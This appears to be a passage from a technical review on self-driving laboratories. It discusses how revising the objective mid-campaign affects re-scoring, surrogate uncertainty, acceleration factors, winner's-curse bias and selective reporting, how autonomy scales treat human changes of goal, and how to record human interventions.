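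Giving old scores less weight makes more sense when they are roughly right but out of date, for example because the equipment has drifted. Re-scoring can't correct for drift, because the raw data were collected before the equipment changed. When Fernandes Junior and colleagues moved the true optimum every ten steps, neither separate models nor a combined one could track it. Wakabayashi and Otsuka suggest repeating a reference experiment to check whether old and new results are still comparable.

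### What old comparisons are worth

If a judge supplied comparisons instead of scores, their usefulness after the objective changes depends on the question the judge answered. Suppose a judge had compared all ten pairs of the first five films for conductivity alone. The answers are still correct about conductivity, and a model of conductivity can still use them. If they are treated as answers about which film is better overall, however, eight of the ten reverse under the new score, and only film 2 over film 1 and film 3 over film 1 still hold.

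Some comparisons still hold when the trade-off changes. Film 8 beats film 7 on both conductivity and coverage, so it scores higher under any formula that rewards both. This isn't true of any pair among the first five films, because every gain in conductivity came with a loss of coverage. A search that is exploiting a loophole in the objective tends to produce pairs with this kind of trade-off, and comparisons between them become much less useful once the loophole is closed.

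Repeating some of the old comparisons under the new goal often takes little time. At the fusion physicists' pace, a judge with several hundred old answers can repeat a random 50 in half an hour. The chemists at Novartis changed about one answer in five even when the goal stayed the same. If a judge with similar consistency reverses about ten of the 50, the old answers can probably be kept, but if the judge reverses 25, they are no better than chance under the new goal.

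### Where the refitted model is weakest

Re-scoring changes the model's predictions but not the places where the laboratory has data. The formula for a Gaussian process's uncertainty shows this:

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − **k**ᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹**k**.

Here k(x, x) is the uncertainty before any data, **k** lists the kernel values between x and each measured setting, K holds the kernel values between the measured settings, σₙ² is the noise variance and I is the identity matrix. The scores don't appear in the formula, so re-scoring doesn't change the model's uncertainty at any setting as long as the kernel and the noise stay the same.

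The model is therefore most uncertain where the search took few samples because of the old objective. With the common kernel described at the start, a single precise measurement cuts the uncertainty to 47% of its starting value half a length scale away, and to 80% a full length scale away. At three length scales it makes almost no difference. Suppose hot drying made the films conduct well but also made them crack. The old search would have moved towards high temperatures and left cool, slow drying almost untested, although that region may now be the best.

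The predictions there can also mislead, because they fall back on the prior guess, which is often the average of all the scores. The first five films have an average new score of 38.6, pulled down by the cracked films. A model that uses this average as its prior guess would predict about 38.6 for cool drying, mostly because of the results for films dried hot. The operator can at least take a large uncertainty as a warning, and an acquisition function with a large bonus for uncertainty will eventually select experiments there.

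A wrong prediction is worse when its stated uncertainty is low. The software normally re-estimates the length scale after re-scoring, and five films from one part of the range provide little information for that estimate. If the estimate is too long, the model extends a trend from the hot region into the cool one and reports little uncertainty there.

In the sixth step, the team tests for this by picking perhaps six settings far from all the earlier ones, writing down the model's predictions, and making the films. If the model's uncertainty is about right, roughly two of the six results should fall more than one standard deviation from the prediction. If five do, the model is overconfident, and the team should explore more widely before concentrating on the settings predicted to be best.

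### Three curves from the same eight films

When the search resumes, the new version number should cover both the formula and the script that computes it. Each film's record should keep both scores and the version used to choose the film, as in the first table. Without the version, nobody can later interpret a plot of the running best, because the same eight films produce three very different curves.

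| Running best after film | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old score throughout | 40 | 55 | 62 | 78 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| New score throughout | 38.0 | 49.5 | 49.5 | 49.5 | 49.5 | 53.4 | 58.6 | 62.0 |
| Spliced at the revision | 40 | 55 | 62 | 78 | 90 | 53.4 | 58.6 | 62.0 |

Under the old score, the curve climbs steeply to 90 and then stays flat. It doesn't show the cracks or anything the team gained after the revision, so the last three films look like wasted effort.

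Under the new score, the curve reaches 49.5 at film 2, stays there until film 5, and then rises to 62.0 at film 8. This curve is the best guide to the quality of the films, and it shows that film 8 scores 25% higher than any film made before the revision. But the software was optimizing the old score for the first five films, and that score was still rising while the new curve was flat. A reader who sees only the new curve could mistake the flat stretch for a stalled search.

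The spliced curve climbs to 90, drops to 53.4 and climbs again. Because it doesn't show the change of formula, a reader might think the laboratory could no longer make its best film. If the plotting program carries the old best score forward instead, the curve stays at 90 and hides the later gains. The size of the break also depends on the units. If coverage were in per cent, film 6 would score 5,336, and the same revision would look like a large improvement.

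A team should plot the new score throughout, mark the revision between films 5 and 6, and show the old score in a separate panel. Any speed-up figure depends on which curve the team reads it from. Möller and colleagues plot their flow-chemistry campaign in a similar way. One panel shows the yield of all 23 valid experiments, with shading that marks where the operator dropped the "green" objective. The other plots the same experiments by yield and green score. They didn't need to re-score anything, because the platform had measured yield from the first experiment.

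## What a revision does to the campaign's statistics

Re-scoring gives every sample a value under the new objective, but a campaign report usually contains other numbers too. These may include how much faster the loop worked than an alternative, how good the best sample is, and how certain the team is about either. A revision affects these numbers in different ways. In the earlier example of eight conductive films, the laboratory made films 1 to 5 to raise conductivity alone, and films 6 to 8 to raise conductivity multiplied by coverage.

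| Reported number | What happens to it after a revision |
|---|---|
| Acceleration factor | Needs recalculating under one objective, counting from the first experiment |
| Enhancement factor | Needs recalculating, and depends on where the new score has its zero |
| Best value | The sample is unaffected, but its score is probably too high until somebody repeats it |
| p-value or error rate | Too optimistic if the results influenced the choice of objective |
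| Average over all samples | Describes where the search went, not how good the recipes are |
| Surrogate model's uncertainty | Still valid for measured properties if the model's assumptions are sound |

### How fast the loop was

Adesiji and colleagues define two measures of progress. The acceleration factor is

AF = n_ref / n_loop,

where n_ref and n_loop are the numbers of experiments that the reference method and the loop need to reach the same score. The enhancement factor compares the best scores after the same number of experiments:

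EF(n) = (loop's best score after n) / (reference's best score after n).

In a literature search, only 40% of 111 papers on self-driving laboratories reported a benchmark. Acceleration factors ranged from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6. Enhancement factors based on the measured property were between 1 and 2. Other papers used "enhancement factor" to mean the number of good candidates relative to the reference, and one of those values reached 23.

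A revision changes the enhancement factor more easily than the acceleration factor. Suppose the film campaign's best score after eight films is 62 and a reference's best is 50, which gives an enhancement factor of 1.24. If the team adds 100 points to every score, the factor falls to 162/150, or 1.08, although the films are the same as before. Such a shift doesn't affect the acceleration factor, and neither does any other change that keeps the samples in the same order. But a revision usually changes the order. Film 5 went from first to last among the first five films, so no factor calculated under the old score is valid for the new one.

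The acceleration factor also depends heavily on the target score. For one campaign on 3D-printed structures, Adesiji and colleagues list a factor of 18 when the target was the best result from a reference grid, and 56 when it was the best result from Bayesian optimization.

Suppose a reference method needs 14 experiments to reach a score of 58 under the new objective. Film 7, at 58.6, is the first of the eight films to reach 58. If the team counts from the start of the campaign, the acceleration factor is 14/7, or 2. If it counts from the revision, film 7 is the second film, and the factor is 14/2, or 7. If it uses the spliced curve, the factor appears to be 14/3, or 4.7, because film 3 passed 58 under the old score, but this compares conductivity in one search with conductivity times coverage in the other.

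The factor of 2 is the fairer figure, because the factor of 7 leaves out the first five films, which the team needed to discover that cracks mattered. A team could arrive at 7 without dishonesty, just by describing films 1 to 5 as preliminary work. Adesiji and colleagues note that benchmarks often leave out the experiments that researchers used to set the range of parameters or develop the laboratory, so a reader might not find the omission unusual.

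### What a fair reference has to share

A reference is fair only if it had the same objective, the same starting data and the same chance to revise as the loop.

If the reference is a random search, the team can re-score its samples under any formula, because no score influenced the choice of recipes. If the reference used Bayesian optimization or a chemist's judgement, the team has to run it again under the new objective. If the original goal was higher conductivity, the search probably also led to cracked films, and re-scoring those films would make the reference method look worse than it is.

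If the count begins at the revision, a reference that learns from results should start with the results from films 1 to 5, as the loop did. If it needs six more films to reach 58 and the loop needed two, the factor is 3.

The chance to revise is the hardest condition to meet. In the example, people looked at photographs of the loop's films and corrected the score. If nobody looked at the reference's films, the comparison combines the algorithm's contribution with that of the people who noticed the cracks. To separate them, a team would have to run four campaigns, using each method with and without a revision. That may be possible with food colouring, but few laboratories could afford it with anything expensive. Most teams can only state that the factor describes the loop and its operators together.

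Chance is a further difficulty, even with a random reference. Adesiji and colleagues give a formula for the typical best score y_n after n random experiments:

F(y_n)ⁿ = 1/2,

where F(y) is the fraction of recipes that score below y. If a random search typically needs 14 experiments to reach 58, then F(58) is 0.95, and about one recipe in 20 scores that high. With those odds, about a quarter of random searches succeed within 6 experiments, and a quarter need more than 28. The acceleration factor counted from the start would be below 1 in the first case and above 4 in the second, with the same loop and the same eight films. Averaging over several random runs reduces this problem. A team with 50 random films can also shuffle their order on a computer and see how much the count varies.

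### Why the best value is usually too high

A campaign normally reports its highest reading, which luck inflates just as it inflates the top prediction of a stand-in judge. If a laboratory measures 10 equally good films once each, the highest reading exceeds their true score by about 1.5 standard deviations of the measurement noise on average. The excess is about 2.5 standard deviations with 100 films and about 3.2 with 1,000. If every film has a true score of 60 and the noise has a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest of 100 readings will average about 65.

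*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect in business decisions. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the option with the highest estimate is, on average, worse than estimated, because choosing the highest favours options whose estimates happened to be too high.

Samples in a real campaign aren't equally good, and a clear leader needs little correction. According to *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024), the bias is a problem especially when the winner has many close competitors. A successful search produces close competitors because its last samples are near the optimum.

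A revision can make the bias worse. Each version of the formula ranks the stored samples differently, and if the team keeps the version with the most impressive winner, it has selected twice, once among samples and once among formulas. A revision also changes the noise in the score. If conductivity and coverage each have a random error of 3%, their product has an error of about 4%, so a noise estimate for the old score is too small for the new one. The team can re-estimate the noise by re-scoring earlier repeats of the same recipe.

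An inflated record also affects claims about speed. Researchers often use the campaign's highest score as the target when they calculate the acceleration factor. If luck raised that score, the reference has to reach a value above the material's true performance, which can inflate the acceleration factor.

In the Boston energy-absorption campaign, Snapp and colleagues repeated tests of their 75.2% design, Palm. The repeats averaged 73.1%, plus or minus 0.9, which reduced the lead over the earlier record of 71.8% from 3.4 percentage points to 1.3. If 0.9 is the standard deviation of a single test, the original reading was 2.3 standard deviations above the design's average. The highest reading from about 60 equally good shells would, on average, be that far above their mean, and the campaign had produced more than 13,000 valid results. On the same assumption, a new Palm shell would score below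 the old record about once in 13 tests.

The repeats also changed which design ranked first. A second design, Willow, averaged 73.3% over 15 samples made in the same way, again with a spread of 0.9. The uncertainty of that average is 0.9/√15, or about 0.2, so Willow's lead of 1.5 points over the old record is very unlikely to be due to measurement error. The team picked Willow for its high average, which also introduces a little selection bias, but the bias can't be large when the uncertainty is 0.2. The claim to a new record therefore holds, although the 75.2% in the paper's abstract overstates either design's average.

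### Choosing an objective after seeing the results

Some reports go beyond a best sample and claim that one method or ingredient is better than another. Suppose a team makes ten films with an additive and ten without, and the additive in fact does nothing. A test with a 5% error rate has a 5% chance of finding an improvement anyway. If the team can choose among five scores, and the five tests are independent, the chance that at least one of them finds an improvement is

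1 − 0.95⁵ = 0.23.

Scores calculated from the same films are usually correlated, so the chance of at least one false positive across five scores, each tested at 5%, lies between 5% and 23%. It would be near 5% if the scores differed only slightly in how they penalise cracks, and could approach 23% if they measured conductivity, transparency, adhesion, smoothness and cost. Testing each score at 1% keeps the overall chance at or below 5%, but the team then needs more films to detect a real improvement.

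Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that calculating only one new score, which many scientists would offer as a defence, isn't a complete one, because the error rate depends on which analysis the researchers would have done if the data had come out differently. The film team added coverage to the score after seeing cracks. It would have added adhesion if the films had peeled at the edges, or transparency if they had turned cloudy. Each choice would have been sensible, and nobody would have gone looking for a favourable result, but a p-value calculated as if coverage had been the only possible choice is too small.

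Gelman and Loken also explain that having multiple possible analyses matters less when real differences are large, samples are large and measurement errors are small. The coverage of the first five films fell from 0.95 to 0.30, which no camera error could explain, so the evidence for cracking is convincing without a corrected p-value. A revision that turns a 2% disadvantage into a 3% advantage deserves much more suspicion.

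A team can make the problem worse by hiding the change. *HARKing* (Kerr, 1998) introduced the term "hypothesizing after the results are known" for presenting an idea that came from the results as if it had come before them. A paper would do this if it introduced conductivity times coverage as the campaign's goal without mentioning that the first five films pursued something else. *When Does HARKing Hurt?* (Rubin, 2017) also includes in its definition removing a hypothesis because of the results, which would cover a paper that leaves out the abandoned score.

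Scientists disagree about how much harm the practice does. Rubin (2022), in *The Costs of HARKing*, reviews twelve harms that Kerr proposed and argues that they are either misconceived or lack evidence. An explanation isn't less true because someone thought of it late, and readers can judge a formula on its merits whenever it was written. This is a good defence of the formula, but not of an acceleration factor or a p-value, because those numbers depend on what the team did and in what order.

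A short article with the same title illustrates the practice with a sharpshooter who fires at a barn and then paints targets around the bullet holes. In the film campaign, film 2 is like one of those bullet holes, because the team already had its photograph when it wrote the formula that ranked it best of the first five. Films 6 to 8 came after the formula was written, and all three beat film 2, so they are much better evidence that the new objective can guide a search.

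### How far the comparison with clinical trials goes

Medicine has the most experience with goals that change after results arrive. Clinical trial researchers state in advance which outcomes they will measure, such as deaths within a year, and usually file the list in a public register. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (*COMPare*, 2019) compared these plans with the published reports of all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published in six weeks of 2015. They found discrepancies in 58. The reports left out 45% of the planned secondary outcomes and added 365 new outcomes without stating that they were new.

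Goldacre and colleagues counted a new outcome as correctly reported if the paper openly declared it, because there are often valid reasons for a change. They added two outcomes to their own study at the end and said so. By this standard, the film team's revision would be acceptable as long as the paper reported it.

Revising a campaign's objective resembles changing a clinical trial's outcome measure in the way that matters most to a reader. In both cases the researchers choose what to emphasise after seeing the results, and only they know what they rejected unless they publish it. A dated record of each objective could show readers what changed and when, as a trial register does.

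Switching outcomes at the end of a trial changes only the analysis, since the patients have already been treated, so fresh evidence for the new outcome usually has to come from another trial. Revising a campaign's objective also changes which experiments come next. The early samples, chosen for the old objective, suit the new one badly, but the later samples are chosen to address it, so the same campaign can supply fresh evidence.

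Remaking a material is also much easier than repeating a trial. Correcting a report that exaggerates a drug's benefit may take years and thousands of patients, whereas another laboratory with the right furnace can often check a film in a day. Trials estimate an average effect, often a small one, while materials campaigns usually aim to find a single recipe that works. A campaign report that claims an average effect, such as the benefit of an additive, should therefore meet the same standard as a trial.

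### When earlier results choose the next experiment

Even without a revision, a self-driving laboratory breaks an assumption behind many common statistics, which is that nobody used the results to decide what to measure. A Bayesian model can cope with this. Let f be the unknown relation between settings and scores. After a campaign, the probability of f given the data is proportional to

p(f) × P(results | settings, f) × P(choice of settings | earlier results).

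The last factor describes how the software or a scientist chose each experiment. It depends on the earlier results but not directly on f, so it is the same for every possible f and cancels out. Even if the team tried cool drying only because film 5 cracked, the model can use film 6 as if the team had planned its settings months earlier.

The cancellation holds only if the model contains all the information that influenced the choices, including failed experiments. If the team deletes films because they scored badly, or avoids a region because of a smell that nobody recorded, the choice depends on something missing from the model.

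The prior p(f) also has to be reasonable. De Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, examine the related practice of checking results to decide whether to collect more data. They repeat simulations in which sampling stops once the odds for one hypothesis reach 10 to 1. The stated odds match how often each hypothesis is true because the simulations draw the truth from the same prior that the model uses. With default priors, which researchers choose for convenience, the two can differ. The kernel of a Gaussian process is often such a default, and after a revision the software may re-estimate its length scale from data chosen under the abandoned objective.

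A wrong prior can cause lasting errors. Neiswanger and Ramdas (2020), in *Uncertainty quantification using martingales for misspecified Gaussian processes*, give an example in which a Gaussian process with the wrong settings was already confident and inaccurate after three observations and had not recovered after 60.

Simple averages have a different problem. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) proved that if a procedure takes more samples of whatever looks good, the average for each option tends to be too low. For example, suppose two recipes each produce a working film half the time. The laboratory makes one film of each, then a third film of whichever recipe did better, choosing the first recipe if they tie.

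- If the first recipe's first film works, the recipe gets another film, and its average success rate is 75% over the two possible results.
- If both first films fail, it also gets another film, and its average is 25%.
- If its film fails and the other recipe's film works, it gets no second chance, and its average stays at 0%.

These cases have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so the expected average is 43.75%, not 50%. It is lower because further films correct a lucky start but often don't correct an unlucky one.

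This is compatible with the point about inflated winners because the two results cover different cases. Nie and colleagues consider a recipe and a stopping time that were both fixed in advance. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, call the earlier result misleading for practitioners, who usually stop when they like what they see and then report the best option. Both habits push the average upwards. If a laboratory makes films from a recipe that works half the time and stops at the first success, the expected success rate in its records is 69%. Together, the choices of what to sample, when to stop and which option to report can bias the average in either direction.

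People tend to abandon an objective after a run of disappointing samples, so the last scores before a revision are likely to be worse than the same recipes would average if repeated. Comparing them with the scores afterwards will exaggerate the improvement. In the film example, the average new score rises from 38.6 for the first five films to 58.0 for the last three. The rise reflects a real change in where the laboratory was searching, but it isn't an estimate of how much the new objective would improve the next campaign.

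Confidence intervals have the same problems, and another arises when a team uses the data to choose what to test. A team might notice that films dried between 40 and 50 degrees scored well and films dried above 90 degrees scored badly, then test whether the two groups differ. Nishino, Shiraishi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Post-ADC Inference* that the team has used the same measurements to choose the experiments, choose the groups and test the difference. The ordinary test is therefore likely to find differences that don't exist.

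They calculate how large a difference chance alone could produce, considering only datasets that would have led to the same experiments and the same groups. The resulting p-values and intervals are exact and need no assumptions about f, although the noise must be normally distributed with known variance. The method covers Bayesian optimization with an upper confidence bound, but explicit rules must determine how the data lead to the experiments and to the question being tested. A team could perhaps meet this condition by writing a rule for revisions in advance, since nobody can say afterwards how a scientist would have reacted to photographs that the campaign never produced.

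### Remedies and their costs

Repeating the winner is the simplest remedy for an inflated best value. The average of the repeats has no selection bias if it excludes the reading that made the sample the winner. Its uncertainty falls with the square root of the number of repeats, so four repeats halve it and 16 reduce it to a quarter. The repeats should come from different days or machines, because five films from one batch may share a fault that happens to raise their readings. Repeating several leading designs also makes sense, as the Boston results show, but choosing the best of them brings back some of the bias. If five designs are equally good and each gets four repeats, the highest average will still be about 0.6 noise standard deviations too high.

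Statisticians have also developed corrections for winners that nobody can remake. The method in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* produces an interval that approaches the ordinary one as the winner's lead grows. Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, obtain shorter intervals than earlier methods by adding randomness to the selection. A Bayesian estimate can instead pull the winner's score towards the scores of similar samples, but Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, warn that such estimates are sensitive to the prior, perhaps especially after selection. *Valuing Winners* (2026) adds that the right correction depends on the decision it will inform. Estimating film 8's true score is a different problem from estimating how far it falls short of the best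 possible film. If a laboratory can make another film by tomorrow, repeats are usually easier to carry out and explain than these corrections.

To support a claim about speed, a team can freeze the final phase by fixing the objective, the model, the ranges and the number of experiments, then letting the loop run without changes. It can also run a reference from the same data under identical conditions. Freezing the phase uses up experiments and prevents people from correcting problems they notice. In a frozen phase, the Boston team would have had to let its robot arm keep bending warm shells or restart the phase.

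A held-out test uses samples kept out of the search. Nie and colleagues describe a version that takes two samples at every step, one to guide the search and one for the final estimate. This removes the bias but halves the data available for the estimate. In their short simulations, the total error, which combines bias and random scatter, was between 1% and 35% larger than with ordinary biased averages. They also developed a correction that uses all the data and removed more than 80% of the bias in those simulations. It requires an exact description of the selection rule and deliberate randomness in the choices, so it can't repair a finished campaign or account for a scientist's sudden change of mind.

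For campaigns that may need a revision, a small set of samples at random settings is probably a better use of the budget. If the laboratory makes ten such films at the start and hides their results from the software, no version of the objective will have influenced the choice of recipes. The team can re-score the films after any revision, use them to check the model's predictions, and count them towards a random reference. The drawback is that the laboratory has to make ten films that are unlikely to be among the best.

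Reporting the results under every version of the objective takes almost no extra work if the raw data exist. Film 5 ranks first under the old objective, with a score of 90, and film 8 ranks first under the new one, with 62.0. The team can also vary the power of coverage in the formula, and film 8 ranks first for any power above about 0.27. A reader who thinks cracks matter at least moderately can therefore accept film 8 without agreeing on the exact formula. This check shows how much the choice of objective matters, but it doesn't reduce measurement noise in the scores.

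The last remedy is a method that remains valid whenever the team stops. An ordinary 95% interval has a 5% chance of being wrong at one time fixed in advance. If a team checks it after every experiment, the chance that it is wrong at some point is much higher. Neiswanger and Ramdas construct a band around f that has at most a 5% chance of ever being wrong, however long the campaign lasts and whatever rule chooses the experiments. For each possible f, they calculate

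R = (plausibility of f before the data) / (plausibility of f now),

and keep f in the band as long as R is below 20. For the true f, the average value of R stays at 1 throughout the campaign, and a theorem from 1939 then limits the chance that it ever reaches 20 to 1 in 20. The prior may be wrong, but the noise model has to be right, and the researchers must set some limit on how irregular f can be. The price is a wider band than an ordinary Gaussian process gives when its prior is correct.

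A team that constructs such bands for the measured properties can still use them after revising its objective. Suppose it constructs one for conductivity and one for coverage, each with a 2.5% chance of ever being wrong. For film 8's recipe, they might give a conductivity between 63 and 69 and a coverage between 0.91 and 0.97. The new score then lies between 57.3 and 66.9. If both bands are right, so is the range for any formula calculated from them, including one that somebody invents after looking at all the data. However, the ranges are wide, and the team must have measured both properties, because a band for the old score alone would not give a useful range for the new one.

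### When a campaign can do without error rates

Many materials scientists would reply that they are exploring, not testing hypotheses. If a paper claims only that a recipe produces a particular material, others can check the claim by following the recipe. How the team found the recipe, and how often it changed its objective, has no effect on whether the recipe works. Snapp and colleagues take a similar position, since their main aim was to discover new structures.

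The reply is right about claims of that kind. Fifteen Willow shells that average 73.3% are good evidence about Willow, and correcting for the number of revised objectives would not make that evidence stronger or weaker. The claim should give the average that others can expect, with its spread, instead of the best single reading. It should also include enough detail for somebody else to make the material. Snapp and colleagues note that their shells contain small, repeatable features of the printing process, such as scalloped walls, that are missing from the digital design. Another laboratory with a different kind of printer might therefore get a different efficiency from the same file.

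Most papers, however, claim more than a recipe. Remaking the best material can't confirm that the loop was six times faster, or that an additive improves films in general, because those claims cover more than one material. The same applies to design rules drawn from a campaign's data. In the Boston results, every shell with an efficiency of at least 65% filled between 5% and 21% of its volume. There is a physical reason to expect this, because a dense shell packs solid early and then stops cushioning. But the team's rule favouring light shells also gave dense ones fewer chances to do well. A short search restricted to denser shells would show whether any of them can reach 65%.

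## Judging and reporting whether the loop ran autonomously

"Autonomous" can mean that nobody handled the equipment, that nobody chose the next experiment, or that nobody chose the goal. A campaign can meet one of these conditions but not the others. In the dye test, machines did the mixing and software picked the recipes, but people fixed the goal beforehand. At the X-ray beamline, agents ran the instrument and a Gaussian process picked the measurements, while a scientist changed the goal several times. SAGA's autopilot revised its own objectives, but people made and tested the molecules it proposed.

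Even the first condition has exceptions. *Democratization of autonomous chemical and materials research with self-driving labs*, by Canty, Bennett and colleagues, describes a closed loop as one without human intervention, but adds that this often leaves out restocking and maintenance. Remote control makes the condition harder to apply. In *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions*, Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues (2026) built a system that lets a person steer a laboratory's robot arm with a 3D mouse when something goes wrong. In one test, operators had to tilt the arm, pick up a fallen vial and put it in its holder. The laboratory still needs a person to recover, even though nobody touches the equipment.

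The second condition is a matter of degree, because people set the ranges the software searches and sometimes pick experiments themselves. Few laboratories claim to meet the third. According to *Artificial intelligence and automation in enzyme engineering*, experts still have to define the objectives and screening thresholds before the cycle begins.

### What the published scales measure

Many scales of laboratory autonomy borrow from the car industry's levels for self-driving vehicles. *Levels of autonomy in synthetic biology engineering* compares the investigator to a driver and the laboratory to a vehicle that the driver steers towards a goal. This analogy may explain why the scales have so little room for a change of objective, since a car is no less autonomous when a passenger picks a new destination halfway. In a laboratory, however, people often change the objective because of what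 the experiments have shown, and the loop is supposed to do the learning from experiments.

Volk and Abolhasani (2024), in *Performance metrics to unleash the power of self-driving labs*, distinguish four degrees of autonomy:

- **Piecewise:** a person carries the data to the algorithm and its choices back to the equipment.
- **Semi-closed-loop:** the algorithm and the equipment communicate directly, but a person does some of the steps, such as measuring samples or resetting the system.
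- **Closed-loop:** the system runs, measures, analyses and chooses experiments without human help.
- **Self-motivated:** the system also sets its own scientific objectives, which no platform had done by 2024.

A closed-loop campaign is hard to classify if people changed its objective partway through. Volk and Abolhasani's degrees of autonomy depend on how much human intervention regular operation requires, and changing the objective isn't part of regular operation, so the campaign would still be closed-loop. But they also describe a closed loop as one in which the user has no influence on the search for the goal, and changing the objective clearly influences that search.

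Later scales have similar gaps. *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories* (Tobias and Wahab, 2025) reviews a scale with five levels and another that rates hardware and software separately. The software rating depends on whether people or computers set the search space and select the experiments. Widening the temperature range would therefore affect the rating, but changing the score that the loop optimises would not. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (Le Houx, 2026) proposes six levels for large shared facilities such as X-ray sources, based on who moves the equipment and who interprets the data. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) has five levels, and the system can reformulate its plans only at the highest.

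| Scale | Who sets the objective | Place for a change that people make mid-campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Volk and Abolhasani | The user, except in self-motivated systems | Unclear |
| Tobias and Wahab, five levels | People, even at Level 5 | None, unless it counts as dealing with an anomaly |
| Tobias and Wahab, hardware and software | Not rated | None |
| Le Houx | Not rated separately | Partial: at Level 4, people can veto major changes that the system proposes |
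| *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* | People at Level 3, and only broad goals at Level 4 | Partial: at Level 4, people set review points |
| *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis* | Not rated separately | None, because only the system's own replanning counts |
| Du and colleagues | The user, with revisions by agents | Yes: the three modes differ in who takes part in revisions |

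Only SAGA's three modes deal directly with who changes the objective, but they don't cover laboratory equipment. The top level of a scale can also be ambiguous. At Le Houx's Level 5, the system forms and tests hypotheses without human intervention. *Progress and Prospect of AI in ARPES Workflow* (2026) adapts the scale to a technique for measuring electrons in solids, but the researcher still defines the objective at its Level 5.

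The level numbers don't carry over from one scale to another, so a paper that reports "Level 4" has to name the scale. Tobias and Wahab put A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley that makes inorganic powders, at Level 4, while Le Houx puts it at Level 5. Tobias and Wahab put a mobile robot chemist at Level 3, while *Cross-disciplinary perspectives on the potential for artificial intelligence across chemistry* puts it at the fourth of five levels.

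An autonomy level also usually describes a platform rather than a campaign. Wu and colleagues place the Boston platform at Level IV because it designs, runs and analyses experiments with minimal human intervention. The rating would be the same however often the team had changed the score.

Medicine has a better model, which laboratories could easily adopt. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* recommends reporting four things separately for clinical robots: what the robot can do, what the AI can recommend, how far the work can proceed without human input, and who sets goals, approves risky actions and remains accountable. This is meant to keep a single label from hiding such differences.

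### Who is in the loop

Snapp and Brown place the operator outside the loop because the operator can adjust settings at any time without slowing the experiments. In *Human-in-the-loop*, Kalinin, Liu and colleagues (2023) apply the title's term to an electron microscope whose operator has almost the same role. Software controls the beam, while the operator watches the results and adjusts the software's rules for choosing measurements.

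The disagreement is mostly about what the phrase means. Snapp and Brown focus on whether the machines have to wait for the operator, while Kalinin and colleagues focus on whether the operator influences the direction of the experiment. In the Boston campaign, the machines didn't wait, but the operators' changes affected which shells the machines made. Snapp and Brown's usage is therefore useful for planning work, but not for assigning credit.

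Deneault and colleagues, whose judge ranked vases and cones by text message, call their campaigns semi-autonomous. This is reasonable, since the software chose the designs but had to wait for a ranking after every third print. The arrangement resembles a semi-closed loop, with the judge in place of a measuring instrument. But readers can't tell from the label that the judge supplied the entire goal. The same label would fit a campaign in which a technician with no say in the goal weighed each print and typed in the result.

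On a stricter reading, any result that depended on a human rewrite of the score is a joint result of people and software. To rewrite the score, somebody has to examine the results, notice a problem that the software missed and work out a remedy, which is part of the learning that the loop was supposed to do. People also write the first score, which could be taken to make every campaign joint, but they write it before the campaign has produced any results.

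The harder problem for this reading is that, as in Boston, a team can usually show that a rewrite came before an improvement, but not that the improvement required it. "Joint result" still fairly describes who did the work, but it doesn't measure how much each side contributed.

Readers also need to know whether the team changed its aim or only its measure of progress, so that they can judge whether it got what it originally set out to get. Kalinin and colleagues separate the overall aim of an experiment, which people may be able to assess only much later, from the "reward", a number available while the experiment runs. The team making conductive films wanted usable films all along and changed only the reward, whereas the Boston team also changed its aim.

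### Why counting interventions misleads

Suppose people refill a machine 100 times during a campaign and change its objective once. Refills make up 99% of the interventions. Skipping a refill would stop the machine for a while, but keeping the old objective might lead to a different material.

The share of the work that people did is no more reliable as a measure. At the X-ray beamline, Luthra and colleagues found that the scientist wrote less than 1% of the text, measured in tokens, but made about a third of the decisions. Of the decisions on ideas made by someone other than the proposer, the scientist made 51–55%. All three figures describe the same person in the same sessions, so a team could pick whichever suited its argument.

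A study from computational research shows what a better record might contain. Fei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MatHarness*, had agents spend several weeks simulating a copper-zinc catalyst, to learn how molecules on its surface affect the position of the zinc atoms. The agents made 13,679 tool calls, and people intervened 16 times:

| Kind of intervention | Number |
|---|---|
| Stating the initial research question | 1 |
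| Correcting a technical problem | 3 |
| Imposing a rule about method | 1 |
| Steering the goal | 2 |
| Approving or settling a decision | 9 |

The one rule about method was among the most important. It discarded eight of the 25 results, those in which a molecule changed zinc's energy preference for the surface by more than 0.5 electronvolts, on the grounds that the simulated surface had rearranged itself. Of the remaining 17 results, 14 support one of the paper's main findings, that most of the molecules tend to keep zinc away from the surface. The rule may well be right, and 14 would still be a majority of 25, but the finding looks much stronger with the rule than without it.

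Fei and colleagues divide the total into two parts:

H = H_cap + H_run.

H_cap covers one-time fixes that the agents can store and reuse, and H_run covers the decisions that people would have to make in every campaign. By their description, the technical corrections and the rule about method belong to H_cap, which leaves 12 interventions in H_run. They regard H_run as the true measure of continuing autonomy. H_run is a sensible way to estimate how much work the next campaign will need, but it is misleading as a measure of this one, because it leaves out the rule that removed a third of the results, treating it as part of the set-up.

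The categories can also hide a change of goal. One of the nine approvals extended the study from copper-rich alloys to zinc-rich ones, which widened the research question.

In another case, it is unclear who deserves credit for changing the goal from studying the molecules alone to studying them together with the shape of the surface. The table of interventions lists the change as human steering, but an appendix describes it as MatHarness's response to evidence. Both accounts could be true if the agents proposed the change and a person decided on it, but the table doesn't separate proposing from deciding. It also doesn't give the time of each intervention or the person's name.

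### What to write down

An intervention record should say what kind of change people made. Five kinds cover most cases:

- supplying or repairing equipment
- deciding which data count
- changing the search, including picking an experiment by hand
- changing the objective
- stopping the campaign

The kind doesn't determine the importance. In Boston, letting warm shells cool was only a repair to a procedure, but a large improvement followed.

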